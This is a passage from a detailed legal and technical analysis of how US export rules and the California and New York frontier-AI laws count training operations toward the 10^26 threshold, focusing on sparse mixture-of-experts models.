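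The rule's introduction also differs from the entry in places, referring to models trained with "more than" 10^26 operations, while the entry covers "10^26 or more". The difference has no practical effect, because no real training run would use exactly 10^26 operations.

The limit for models derived from published ones is 2×10^25 additional operations in the introduction and 2.5×10^25 in the entry. The entry's figure is probably the intended one, since it is a quarter of 10^26 and so matches the 25% alternative. The difference is unlikely to matter for most sparse models. If only active parameters are counted, a developer would have to train DeepSeek-V3 on about 90 trillion more tokens to reach the lower figure and 113 trillion to reach the higher one.

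### From non-enforcement to repeal

The control took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS had issued the control under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, so revoking Executive Order 14110 did not remove it. On 13 May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and had told its staff not to enforce it.

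That announcement did not remove 4E091 from the Commerce Control List. Commerce later told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, that it had only begun rescinding the rule. GAO found that the rule remained legally in effect in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision dated 12 May. BIS had sent a final rule to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrawn it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

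The formal repeal came on 19 November 2026, in an interim final rule about remote access to advanced chips. BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* describes the rule as formalising the rescission BIS announced in May 2025. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a law firm summary, confirms that the rule removed both 4E091 and the provision covering weights trained abroad. Gayed's investment newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026) adds that BIS deleted the warning to cloud companies and the definition of model weights.

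The export control on model weights is therefore no longer in force as of December 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the interim final rule took effect on publication, although it is open for public comment until 19 January 2027. Its main new test is the combined processing performance of the chips that a data centre makes available to certain foreign companies. This is a measure of computing capacity, so it does not require counting a model's training operations.

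In principle, a dispute over model weights exported between May 2025 and November 2026 could still depend on how many operations count under the repealed rule's Technical Note 2. Before the repeal, the law firm Pillsbury advised companies to keep checking whether the rule covered their weights, partly because the government has five years to pursue export violations.

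## How do California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act count computing power?

The 10^26 figure remains in state law. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws mainly require developers of very large models to publish safety information and report serious incidents.

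Both laws define a covered model the same way. The definition counts operations, not parameters, so a sparse model's idle experts add nothing to the total. Neither law specifies how to count the operations, and neither state appears to have issued guidance by December 2026.

### One definition in two laws

California's enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers a model if it is a "foundation model" and its developer trained it with enough computing power to make it a "frontier model". A foundation model is a general-purpose model, which its developer trained on wide-ranging data and designed to produce general output, and which people can adapt to many different tasks. New York's official text, the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), uses the same two-part definition in the same words, except for numbering and cross-references.

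| Phrase in both definitions of a frontier model | Effect on a sparse model |
|---|---|
| "trained using" | The test looks at the computing spent on training, not at the computing needed to run the finished model. |
| "a quantity of computing power" | The law measures this quantity in operations, so the memory that idle experts occupy does not count. |
| "greater than 10^26" | A model at exactly 10^26 operations is not covered. |
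| "integer or floating-point operations" | An 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one. |
| "the original training run" | The long first stage of training counts. |
| "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" | Later training adds to the same total. |

The main phrase comes almost word for word from Executive Order 14110, but the states left out most of the text around it. Neither law has a size requirement like the order's "at least tens of billions of parameters". Neither defines an operation, so they omit the order's puzzling reference to assignments but also give no official answer to whether a multiplication and an addition count as one operation or two. They also lack a worked example like the one in the repealed export control.

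Each law uses the word "parameter" once, to define a model weight as a "numerical parameter in a frontier model" that training adjusts. This definition matters for security because a large developer must describe how it protects unreleased weights, including those of every expert, however rarely the router selects it. But the definition applies only to models that have already crossed the compute threshold, and it does not affect the count.

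### Why the count leaves out idle experts

Both laws repeat the words "trained using" from Executive Order 14110, so the total-parameter count fits them no better than it fitted the order.

A supporter of that count does have one argument under California's law. Courts must construe SB 53 liberally "to effectuate its purposes", one of which is to alert the public to serious risks from the most advanced models. As with the export control, the supporter could say that counting active parameters understates how capable a sparse model is.

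The argument is weak, because a liberal reading can resolve an unclear phrase but cannot make idle parameters count as operations. The legislature also expected the threshold to miss some dangerous models. It acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models "behind the frontier", may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that "additional legislation may be needed" at that point. Lawmakers chose to exclude foundation models below the compute threshold, a change that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists among the amendments that narrowed the bill.

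The instruction to read the law liberally could matter more where the wording is unclear, such as on whether repeated calculations count. New York's article contains no such instruction.

### Later training and planned training

Because later training counts, a model can cross the threshold after its first training run has ended. For example, a first run for a sparse model with 300 billion active parameters and 50 trillion training tokens takes about 9×10^25 operations, which is below the threshold. If the developer then uses 2×10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1×10^26 and the model is covered. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two acts, also warns developers about this.

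Both laws also count planned training. They define a "frontier developer" as a person who has trained a frontier model or "initiated the training of" one, and who has used "or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the test. A company can therefore become a frontier developer at the start of a run, before its chips have performed 10^26 operations. At that point it must rely on a forecast, as it must under the order's duty to report plans.

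The two definitions seem to disagree about whether a model still in training is a frontier model. A frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, which suggests that training must be finished, but a person can have "initiated the training of" a frontier model, which suggests that a model can qualify earlier. The difference could matter if a serious incident happened during training, because developers have to report only incidents that involve frontier models.

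The two laws share a definition but differ in scope. New York's act applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at accredited New York colleges and universities. California's law has no express territorial limit and no academic exemption. Under either law, a business that only uses or hosts other companies' models, or builds applications on them, has not trained a frontier model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) makes this point about New York's law.

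### New York's superseded text

New York's original RAISE Act defined a frontier model differently from California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 on condition that lawmakers would amend it, and she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. The amending act, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the whole original article. Cooley describes the new definition as "lifted nearly verbatim" from California's, and Davis Polk (2026), another law firm, calls the two thresholds identical.

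Some summaries of the RAISE Act are out of date. Mondaq's client alert *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* still gives the original definition, with its cost and distillation tests, and Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law* also describes the original text. Readers can easily recognise such summaries by the terms "computational operations" and "large developers", which are "integer or floating-point operations" and "large frontier developers" in the current law.

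Some copies of the act also still give an old effective date. Counsel Stack's *New York § 1424* (2026) gives 19 March 2026, because the original act was to take effect 90 days after it became law. On paper, the original text would have been in force for eight days before Hochul signed the amendment, which moved the date to 1 January 2027. The official version of the definitions dates from 3 April 2026, and Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420* (2026), a copy checked against the official site in mid-November, shows no later change.

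### What a developer owes above the threshold

Crossing 10^26 operations alone brings fairly few duties. More apply to a "large frontier developer", a frontier developer that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

| Duty | Who owes it | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report when deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model | every frontier developer | yes | yes |
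| Report critical safety incidents to the state | every frontier developer | within 15 days | within 72 hours |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | every frontier developer | yes | yes |
| Refrain from punishing safety staff who report serious dangers | every frontier developer | yes | not in the act |
| Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk | large frontier developers | yes | yes |
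| Summarise risk assessments in the transparency report | large frontier developers | yes | yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | large frontier developers | usually every three months | usually every three months |
| File a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs | large frontier developers | no | yes |

The basic transparency report lists the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, and the developer's website and a way to contact it. This is not demanding, since a developer can include it all in the model card it would probably publish anyway. Critical safety incidents are rare events such as a loss of control that injures someone. If one poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require the developer to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

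The fines apply only to large frontier developers. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, plus $1,000 a day for failing to file the disclosure statement. A smaller company whose model crosses the threshold must meet the basic duties, but neither law sets a civil penalty for ignoring them. In California, its employees could still sue it for retaliation.

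A miscount is therefore most expensive for a company with high revenue and a model close to the threshold. Suppose a developer counts six operations per active parameter per token, estimates that its sparse model took 9.5×10^25 operations to train, and concludes that neither law applies. If attention and the other omitted steps add 13%, as they did for DeepSeek-V3, the real total is about 1.07×10^26. If the developer releases the model without a framework or a transparency report, it could owe up to $2 million in California. In New York it could owe up to $4 million if the second failure counts as a later violation, and the daily penalty would be added to that.

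Acting in good faith might not protect the developer. Both laws excuse a false statement that was honest and reasonable, but they don't extend that exception to missing documents. The developer could still argue for a smaller penalty, since the amount depends on how severe the violation was.

A developer can also overcount. If a high-revenue developer used total parameters for the 1-trillion-parameter sparse model described earlier, it would wrongly put the model above the threshold. It might then write a framework, register in New York and pay part of the regulator's expenses, although the law required none of this.

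Most of these duties apply model by model. If a company has one model above 10^26 operations and a sparse model below that, its transparency report and framework have to cover only the first. California's whistleblower rules are broader because they protect reports about any "foundation model" of a frontier developer. A safety employee who warned of catastrophic risk from the sparse model could therefore be protected. SB 53 also encourages, but does not require, frontier developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold.

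Neither law requires developers to disclose how many operations they used or how they counted them. A company that wrongly decides it is below the threshold would file nothing, so the state may never see the calculation.

### Who can settle a dispute in California

No California agency can issue a binding rule for counting computing power. The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and risk summaries, but SB 53 lets it make regulations only to name federal reporting rules that developers may follow instead of the state's.

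The legislative digests in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that earlier versions of the bill would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a foundation model from time to time. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, lawmakers removed the power to change, by regulation, which developers the law covers and replaced it with yearly recommendations from the California Department of Technology.

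The Attorney General can still bring a counting dispute to court, and is the only official who can sue for the civil penalties. A judge would then have to decide which operations the words "trained using" include. An employee's lawsuit could raise the same question. The whistleblower rules bind only frontier developers, so an employer could argue that it had never trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

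California's Department of Technology must consider whether the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer still match the state of the technology, and make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027. It does not appear to have published them as of December 2026. Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, presents this review as the law's response to models that are risky despite falling below the threshold, and gives DeepSeek's models of the time as an example.

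Under SB 53, the department sends a report to the legislature, which would have to pass a new law to change the definition. Curl (2025) overstates this role in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* by writing that the department "can update this definition".

The law gives the department several criteria, and three of them bear directly on how to count a sparse model:

- Developers should be able to tell early whether the law will cover them, if possible before training. This favours a formula based on active parameters over hardware records.
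- The test should be simple. A fixed formula does better here than a detailed tally of everything the chips did.
- Outsiders should be able to check the result. They can do so with a formula if the developer publishes the number of active parameters and training tokens, as DeepSeek did for V3. They can rarely inspect a company's hardware logs.

All three criteria favour a standard estimate over the executed-operation count, although the current definition, read literally, fits the executed-operation count better. If the department agrees, it could recommend adding a formula to the statute. Current federal export rules no longer contain one it could use. SB 53 also directs the department to align with a federal definition where one exists and suits the law's purposes.

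Curl raises two other counting questions for California officials. One is whether a company that fine-tunes someone else's open model must count the operations used to train the original. The other is whether the count for a model trained on a larger model's outputs should include some of the larger model's operations. He expects New York to face both questions too.

On 18 November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom released expert recommendations on AI safety. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists state-set safety standards, independent testing and the power to order an emergency shutdown among them, but no change to the compute threshold. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports the closest proposal, which would require developers to disclose how much computing they use to automate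 AI development. This is a different quantity from the operations used to train a model.

The same article reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI that week over cyberattacks by the company's agents. Its account of the suit does not mention a dispute about operations. *Trust but Verify*, a report on carrying out SB 53 (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), includes the choice of which companies to cover among the first decisions California faces.

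### Who can settle a dispute in New York

New York's regulator has more power. The act creates an office within the Department of Financial Services and authorises it to adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". The state has named the office the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT.

DIGIT could probably use this power to adopt a counting method. A rule might prescribe six operations per active parameter per token, require developers to add operations for attention separately, and specify whether repeated work counts. DIGIT would have much less room to change the 10^26 figure, because it is in the statute. A rule that counted idle experts would be open to challenge, because it would include operations the developer did not use.

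The office also decides what information the disclosure statement must contain, and it may consider additional reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency. It could therefore require large frontier developers to state their operation counts and explain their methods. It would not automatically get this information from a developer that never files because it believes it is below the threshold.

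Before DIGIT can fine a company for not filing, it must give the company notice and a hearing, where the company could argue that its sparse model took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The Attorney General can separately sue large frontier developers over missing documents, unreported incidents and other violations, and a court could then have to interpret the same definition.

The filing provision penalises anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without a current disclosure statement, but the act never defines that term. The rest of the provision concerns large frontier developers, so "large" almost certainly refers to the developer's revenue, not the model's total parameters.

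From 2028, DIGIT must also publish a yearly report that includes any changes it recommends to the act. As in California, the legislature would have to enact those changes. A DIGIT rule would not bind California's courts, so the two states could count the same model's computing power differently even though their laws use the same words.

New York spent autumn 2026 preparing for the law to take effect. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, a local radio report, says Marc Gilman was appointed as DIGIT's first full-time employee. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state has opened the portal where large frontier developers must register by 1 January 2027. On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

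The Department of Financial Services has issued guidance on when to file risk summaries, but no guidance or draft rule on counting operations appears to be public. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), a compliance guide, advises developers to prepare a memorandum recording the "computing assumptions" they used to decide whether the act covers them. For a sparse model, the most important entries would be the number of active parameters, the number of tokens used in each training stage and any operations the developer left out of the count.

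## Which operations of a sparse training run does the wording leave undecided?

The state laws count the computing power a model was "trained using", while the repealed export control counted the "operations required" for training. The state wording is the vaguer of the two. Idle experts add nothing under either phrase, but the totals can differ when chips do arithmetic that training did not strictly need, such as processing blank entries or repeating a calculation. A model just below 10^26 operations can be covered if this extra arithmetic counts.

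### Padding and dropped tokens

A router rarely spreads tokens evenly across experts, but much training software requires every expert in a layer to process the same number of tokens. *MegaBlocks* (Gale, Narayanan and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual workaround, fixing a capacity for each expert. If an expert receives too few tokens, the software fills the empty places with padding, which the chips also process. If an expert receives too many, the software drops the extra tokens, which continue to the next layer without that expert's contribution.

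Suppose a layer has four experts and the router sends each token to one of them. In a batch of 40,000 tokens, the experts receive 16,000, 12,000, 8,000 and 4,000.

| Capacity per expert | Tokens processed | Tokens dropped | Blanks processed | Total processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 32,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 40,000 |
| 16,000 | 40,000 | 0 | 24,000 | 64,000 |
| no fixed capacity | 40,000 | 0 | almost none | about 40,000 |

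The last row shows the method Gale and colleagues propose. It divides the work into small blocks, so each expert can take a different number of tokens.

Read literally, "trained using" includes the blanks used as padding, because the chips multiply them like any other numbers. With a capacity of 16,000, counting them adds 60% to the experts' arithmetic. "Operations required" excludes them, since the export control's counting note disregarded "implementation and hardware limitations" and padding exists only to accommodate those limitations.

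Neither phrase adds the work that a dropped token skipped. Dropping tokens changes what the model computes, and training the model the developer actually produced did not require the skipped work. The export control therefore did not count that work, even if dropping could be called a hardware limitation.

In the top row, the active-parameter count overstates the useful work by a quarter because it includes dropped tokens, which no expert processes. It still matches the work the chips did, because they processed an empty slot in another expert for each dropped token.

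Padding can add a lot of computation. Gale and colleagues trained small models with 64 experts per layer, one of which processed each token. Avoiding all token drops more than doubled the arithmetic in those layers. It also reduced prediction error by 0.26 compared with a dense baseline, while setting each expert's capacity to the average load reduced it by 0.15. The researchers cite earlier work in which some models needed 11 times the average capacity to avoid drops.

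In DeepSeek-V3, the eight experts selected by the router account for about 123 billion of the 250 billion operations per token. Padding those experts to twice the average load would raise the model's total by about half, and padding them to 11 times the average would multiply it by about six. The method without fixed capacity removes almost all of this waste, so whether padding counts toward a threshold matters mainly for developers who still pad.

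### Running the forward pass twice

Repeated forward passes are the clearest case in which the choice of phrase can decide coverage. Take a sparse model with 300 billion active parameters and 50 trillion training tokens, leaving attention's comparisons between tokens aside:

- The forward pass takes 2 × 300 billion × 50 trillion = 3×10^25 operations.
- The backward pass takes twice as many, 6×10^25.
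- The active-parameter count is therefore 9×10^25, which is below the threshold.
- If the developer saves memory by running every forward pass twice, the chips perform another 3×10^25 operations, for a total of 1.2×10^26.

The developer would need to repeat only slightly more than a third of the forward pass to cross the threshold.

Under "operations required", the count is 9×10^25, because the repeated operations only make up for limited memory. Under "trained using", the more natural count is 1.2×10^26, because the chips used that much computing power for training.

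The best argument against counting repeated work is that it does not make the model more capable. If it counts, two companies could train identical models on identical text, and only the one with less memory would have a covered model. California's instruction to read SB 53 liberally does little to settle this, because repeated work does not make a model more dangerous either. The literal reading, which counts repeated work, is still safer for a developer to plan around because neither law contains an exception for it.

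### Routers, sparse attention and lookup tables

Both phrases include the router's calculations, because a mixture-of-experts model cannot process a token without choosing its experts. They make up about 0.26% of DeepSeek-V3's operations, or 0.6% with the work of sending tokens to the experts and back, so they could affect whether a model crosses the threshold only if it is extremely close.

Sparse attention, which compares each token with only some of the earlier ones, can make a much larger difference. In a passage of 128,000 tokens, DeepSeek-V3's ordinary attention would need nearly a trillion operations per token. Limiting each token to 2,048 comparisons would cut that to about 30 billion, plus the operations needed to choose which tokens to compare.

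If the software calculates only the selected attention comparisons, both "trained using" and "operations required" count those comparisons and the work of selecting them. If it calculates every comparison and then discards most of the results, "trained using" would include the discarded work, but "operations required" would not. The active-parameter count leaves out these comparisons, so it stays the same whichever kind of attention the model uses.

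Lookup tables create the opposite problem, since they contain many parameters but need almost no arithmetic. A language model typically stores a list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. To process a token, the computer finds its list and copies it, so Epoch AI counts zero operations for this step.

In its worked example, about 62 million of the original 2017 transformer's 213 million parameters are in such tables. Multiplying all 213 million by six would give a figure about 40% too high.

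Counting a larger lookup table's parameters as active could mislead someone about whether a model is covered. Suppose the developer of the 300-billion-parameter example added a 100-billion-parameter table and included it in the published active-parameter count. The usual formula would then give 1.2×10^26 operations, although the chips would still perform about 9×10^25. Neither legal phrase supports the higher figure, because copying a stored value is not arithmetic. Developers can avoid this error by checking whether their active-parameter count includes lookup tables before using it in the formula.

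### Low-precision arithmetic

A computer can store a number in 32, 16, 8 or fewer bits. Using fewer bits makes the number less exact, but halving them typically lets a chip perform twice as many operations per second. The state laws do not adjust for the number of bits, and neither did the export control.

Counting 16-bit and 32-bit operations equally makes sense if the count is meant to indicate capability. Erben and colleagues report that a model trained in 32-bit arithmetic performs only marginally better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations.

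Some designs go further and avoid most multiplications. BitNet, for example, restricts its parameters to so few possible values that additions and simple binary operations can replace the multiplications. Erben and colleagues sensibly advise counting the operations actually performed, but they suggest that the usual factor of six could fall as low as 0.16. They get that figure by dividing six by 38.3, the ratio of the energy used by ordinary arithmetic to the energy used by BitNet arithmetic.

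Energy use is a poor substitute for a count of operations. If a single addition replaced each multiplication and addition pair, the factor would fall only to three. A state law that counts operations gives no basis for reducing the factor further just because each operation uses less electricity.

### Text generated during reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model generates attempts and is then trained on them. Generating a token takes two operations per active parameter, while training on it takes six. Generation can still take more operations in total if the developer discards most of the attempts before training.

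Suppose the 300-billion-parameter model, which has already used 9×10^25 operations, writes 20 trillion tokens of attempts and learns from a tenth of them:

| Work counted | Operations added | Model's total |
|---|---|---|
| learning only | 3.6×10^24 | 9.4×10^25 |
| learning, and writing the attempts kept | 4.8×10^24 | 9.5×10^25 |
| learning, and writing all the attempts | 1.56×10^25 | 1.06×10^26 |

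The state laws expressly include reinforcement learning, which requires the model to generate attempts. The natural reading is that the operations used to generate every attempt count, even if the developer discards the result. Generating attempts and training on them work only together, though a developer could argue that a model generating text is in use rather than in training. The phrase "operations required to perform all steps" also fits the full count, because the developer cannot pick the best attempts without generating the others.

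The European Commission (2025) reached a similar result in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. If a developer generates 100 samples for a non-public data set and trains on the best ten, the Commission counts the operations used to generate all 100. Erben and colleagues would also count text that depends on the model's current state, but would let developers exclude outputs never used to update the model. Under their approach, the model in the table could stay below 10^26.

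Another model often scores the attempts. The Commission leaves out the operations used to train this scoring model. Erben and colleagues would count the operations used to run it. The state laws do not address scoring models.

These later stages vary widely in size. Erben and colleagues estimate that one stage of fine-tuning on preferred answers took about 5×10^20 operations for Tülu 405B, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the original model's training. They describe training for reasoning as a significant share of DeepSeek's total computing.

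### Abandoned runs and combined models

Developers train many experimental models that they never release. The state thresholds apply to the computing power a particular model was "trained using", so training a separate model that the developer later abandoned should not count. That computing did not change the final model's parameters, even if the developer learned something useful from the failure.

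Operations lost to a failure during the main run are harder to classify. When chips break or training becomes unstable, the developer returns to a saved copy of the model and repeats the lost steps. The state laws' wording arguably includes the lost steps because they were part of "the original training run", while "operations required" probably does not. The effect is usually small. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that chip failures about every three hours lowered utilisation in Llama 3's training by only 1%.

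A developer can also build a sparse model from models it has already trained, using each older model's parameters as the starting parameters for one expert. Erben and colleagues consider a mixture-of-experts model built from ten models, each trained with 10^25 operations. They recommend counting only the largest contribution, 10^25, because combining models does not necessarily create new capabilities. They acknowledge that developers could exploit this rule to hide operations.

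The European Commission would add the contributions together, for a total of 10^26. The Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute*, the industry brief that commenters recommended to BIS, would do the same as long as the developer trains the combined model further.

Adding the models' operations together is also the better reading of the state laws, because they count the original training and later modifications towards one total. A total of exactly 10^26 operations would not exceed the threshold, but any further training to make the experts work together would push it over. The answer is less clear if other companies trained some of the ten models, since the laws do not specify whose computing counts.

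### Estimates from chip-hours

A developer can also estimate operations from hardware records by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and their utilisation (the share of peak speed they achieved). Idle experts do not inflate the estimate because it is based on the work the chips did rather than the model's size.

When a developer does not publish its utilisation, Epoch AI estimates it from similar models, typically at 30–50% for large runs. Applying that range to DeepSeek-V3's 2.664 million chip-hours and a 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations per second gives 2.8×10^24 to 4.7×10^24 operations. DeepSeek's own data imply 3.7×10^24, which falls between those two figures.

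The result depends on applying the utilisation rate to the right peak speed. DeepSeek did most of the training computation in 8-bit arithmetic, which has twice the peak speed of 16-bit. Assuming 30–50% utilisation of the 8-bit peak gives between 5.7×10^24 and 9.5×10^24 operations, which is too high because the chips achieved only about a fifth of that peak.

Advertised chip speeds can cause a similar error, because manufacturers may quote the speed of a mode that skips zeros. This mode doubles the chip's speed but works only when two of every four values are zero.

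An example in *Dense vs Sparse Tensor Core Performance (FP16)*, a question on NVIDIA's developer forum, shows why the doubled figure is misleading. Without zeros, the example needs 2,048 multiply-and-add steps, which take four clock cycles at 512 steps per cycle. With half the values set to zero, it needs 1,024 steps and two cycles. The chip still performs 512 steps per cycle, although the advertised speed is 1,024. The reference page *peak FLOPS* also states that the chip does not do twice as much arithmetic.

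A mixture-of-experts model does not normally benefit from this mode, because the experts that run are ordinary dense networks. The model is sparse only because the other experts are idle. Since "sparse" describes both the model and the mode, someone could easily use the wrong speed.

Suppose a developer trains a mixture-of-experts model for 88 days on 20,000 chips, each running at 40% of its true peak of 989 trillion operations per second. Together, the chips perform about 6×10^25 operations. Calculating with 40% of the doubled speed instead gives 1.2×10^26, which would wrongly put the model above the threshold.

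For models with this pattern of zeros, Erben and colleagues advise using the corresponding peak speed. If they mean the doubled speed, the estimate would include the skipped zeros, which their own parameter-based method leaves out. Using the ordinary peak speed would bring the estimate closer to the number of operations performed.

An estimate based on utilisation can also depend on whether it counts repeated work. For the borderline model that ran each forward pass twice, a developer would get 1.2×10^26 operations if it measured everything its chips did, and 9×10^25 if it used model FLOP utilisation, which excludes repeats.

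Erben and colleagues recommend combining a hardware estimate and a parameter-based estimate through their harmonic mean, an average that leans towards the lower figure. If the two estimates were 1.2×10^26 and 9×10^25, the result would be 1.03×10^26, just above the threshold. Averaging is a reasonable way to handle measurement error, but here the two estimates differ because they include different operations, so averaging them does not settle which operations the law counts.

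### Sparsity in the chip controls

For chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has settled whether skipped zeros count. Export control entry 3A090 covers advanced chips according to their "total processing performance". To calculate it, an exporter multiplies a chip's peak number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second, by two and then by the length of the numbers in bits. The text appears in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), whose technical notes require exporters to use the speed for dense matrices, "without sparsity", when a chip can process both sparse and dense matrices.

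For example, a chip that performs 200 trillion ordinary 16-bit operations per second scores 3,200. If its manufacturer advertises 400 trillion by assuming that the chip skips zeros, it would score 6,400 on that figure. The note therefore keeps the chip below the main limit of 4,800, although the chip could still meet another test in the entry. According to a trade website that checked the Bureau of Industry and Security's export regulations on 26 August 2026, they still referred licence applicants to these technical notes.

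BIS adopted this measure after a commenter objected that its 2022 chip control, which used trillions of operations per second, did not define an operation. The commenter added that the industry had no consistent definition either. BIS agreed that the calculation was ambiguous and replaced it, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains. California and New York have since enacted laws that count operations without defining them.

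US rules have therefore addressed sparsity for chips but not for models. No federal or state text that set a 10^26 training threshold explained how to count a mixture-of-experts model. The chip note doesn't directly fill that gap, because it concerns zeros within a grid of numbers rather than idle experts. But it does support leaving idle experts out of the count, because it gives no credit for arithmetic that a chip skips.

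The chip rule also gives more weight to operations on longer numbers. A speed of 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second scores the same as 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If the state laws worked this way, training in 8-bit rather than 16-bit arithmetic would halve a model's total, but their wording includes no such adjustment.

### Published counting methods

In February 2025, *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* found only one openly available set of counting guidelines, from the Frontier Model Forum. The Commission published its guidelines in July. Epoch AI's method has a different purpose, to fill in a research database when developers publish incomplete information.

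| Question | Frontier Model Forum | Epoch AI | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to count sparse models | routers may be left out if all approximations together change the total by under 5% | count only active experts | not mentioned |
| Repeated forward passes | excluded | not mentioned | excluded |
| Abandoned experiments | excluded | not mentioned | excluded |
| Number precision | all operations equal | all operations equal | all operations equal |

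Only Epoch AI gives an explicit rule for idle experts. Its formula assumes one forward and one backward pass, which leaves out repeated work, though Epoch doesn't mention this. Epoch's published totals can be lower than totals under the state laws, because Epoch records fine-tuning separately and the laws add later training to the original run.

The general method in the Commission's guidelines is to multiply the number of passes by the operations in each pass. This gives the right result for a sparse model because idle experts perform no operations. The guidelines also give a formula of six operations per parameter per token, which counts all of the model's parameters. They offer it only for some large dense models, but it could mislead the developer of a sparse model.

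The guidelines also contain a doubtful test for when attention is small enough to ignore. A model passes if it has far more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens in a passage. For a passage of 128,000 tokens, that threshold is about 11,000 parameters, so every large language model would pass. Yet at that length, the attention comparisons in DeepSeek-V3 would take more than four times as many operations as all its active parameters. The original test, from Kaplan and colleagues, uses the width of the model's layers instead of the number of parameters. V3's layers are 7,168 numbers wide, which is below 11,000, so it would correctly fail.

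The European Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the reported figure, so a developer could report 9×10^25 operations when the true total was 1.17×10^26. Both figures exceed the EU threshold of 10^25, so the error would not change whether the model crosses it. But the figures fall on either side of the 10^26 threshold in the state laws, which do not allow any margin.

None of these methods binds a US regulator. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, a law firm briefing, explains that the Commission's guidelines are not binding even in the EU, although the Commission will base its enforcement on them. A court in either state, or New York's new AI office, could still treat the methods as evidence of how specialists count. The methods would be most persuasive on repeated forward passes, which both an industry body and a regulator exclude. This agreement is the best outside support for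 placing the borderline model at 9×10^25, but a developer that relied on it would risk a court preferring the literal meaning of "trained using" to expert practice.

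## Which sparse models cross 10^26 operations?

None of the five open sparse models below crosses 10^26 operations if only active parameters count, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5 do if total parameters count. The models most likely to exceed the threshold under either method are closed, and their developers rarely publish the figures needed to check.

### Five models with published figures

Comparing the two counts takes three numbers: total parameters, active parameters and training tokens. Four technical reports give all three:

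- *Kimi K2* (2025), from the Kimi team at the Chinese company Moonshot
- *GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University
- *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which covers a large model called Pro and a smaller one called Flash
- *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), from the chip company NVIDIA.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Active-parameter count | Total-parameter count | Does the choice decide coverage? |
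|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0×10^24 | 9.7×10^25 | no, but only just |
| GLM-5 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8×10^24 | 1.27×10^26 | yes |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7×10^24 | 3.2×10^26 | yes |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5×10^24 | 5.5×10^25 | no |
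| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion | 55 billion | 20 trillion | 6.6×10^24 | 6.6×10^25 | no |

Nemotron 3 Ultra has the most active parameters of the five models but is below the threshold by either count. It uses 10% of its parameters for each token, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2 use about 3%. The two counts differ more when a model uses a smaller share of its parameters, by a factor of 10 for Nemotron and 33 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

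NVIDIA trained most of Nemotron's layers with 4-bit numbers, but this does not lower its total operation count, because the state laws do not adjust for precision.

### DeepSeek-V4-Pro worked in full

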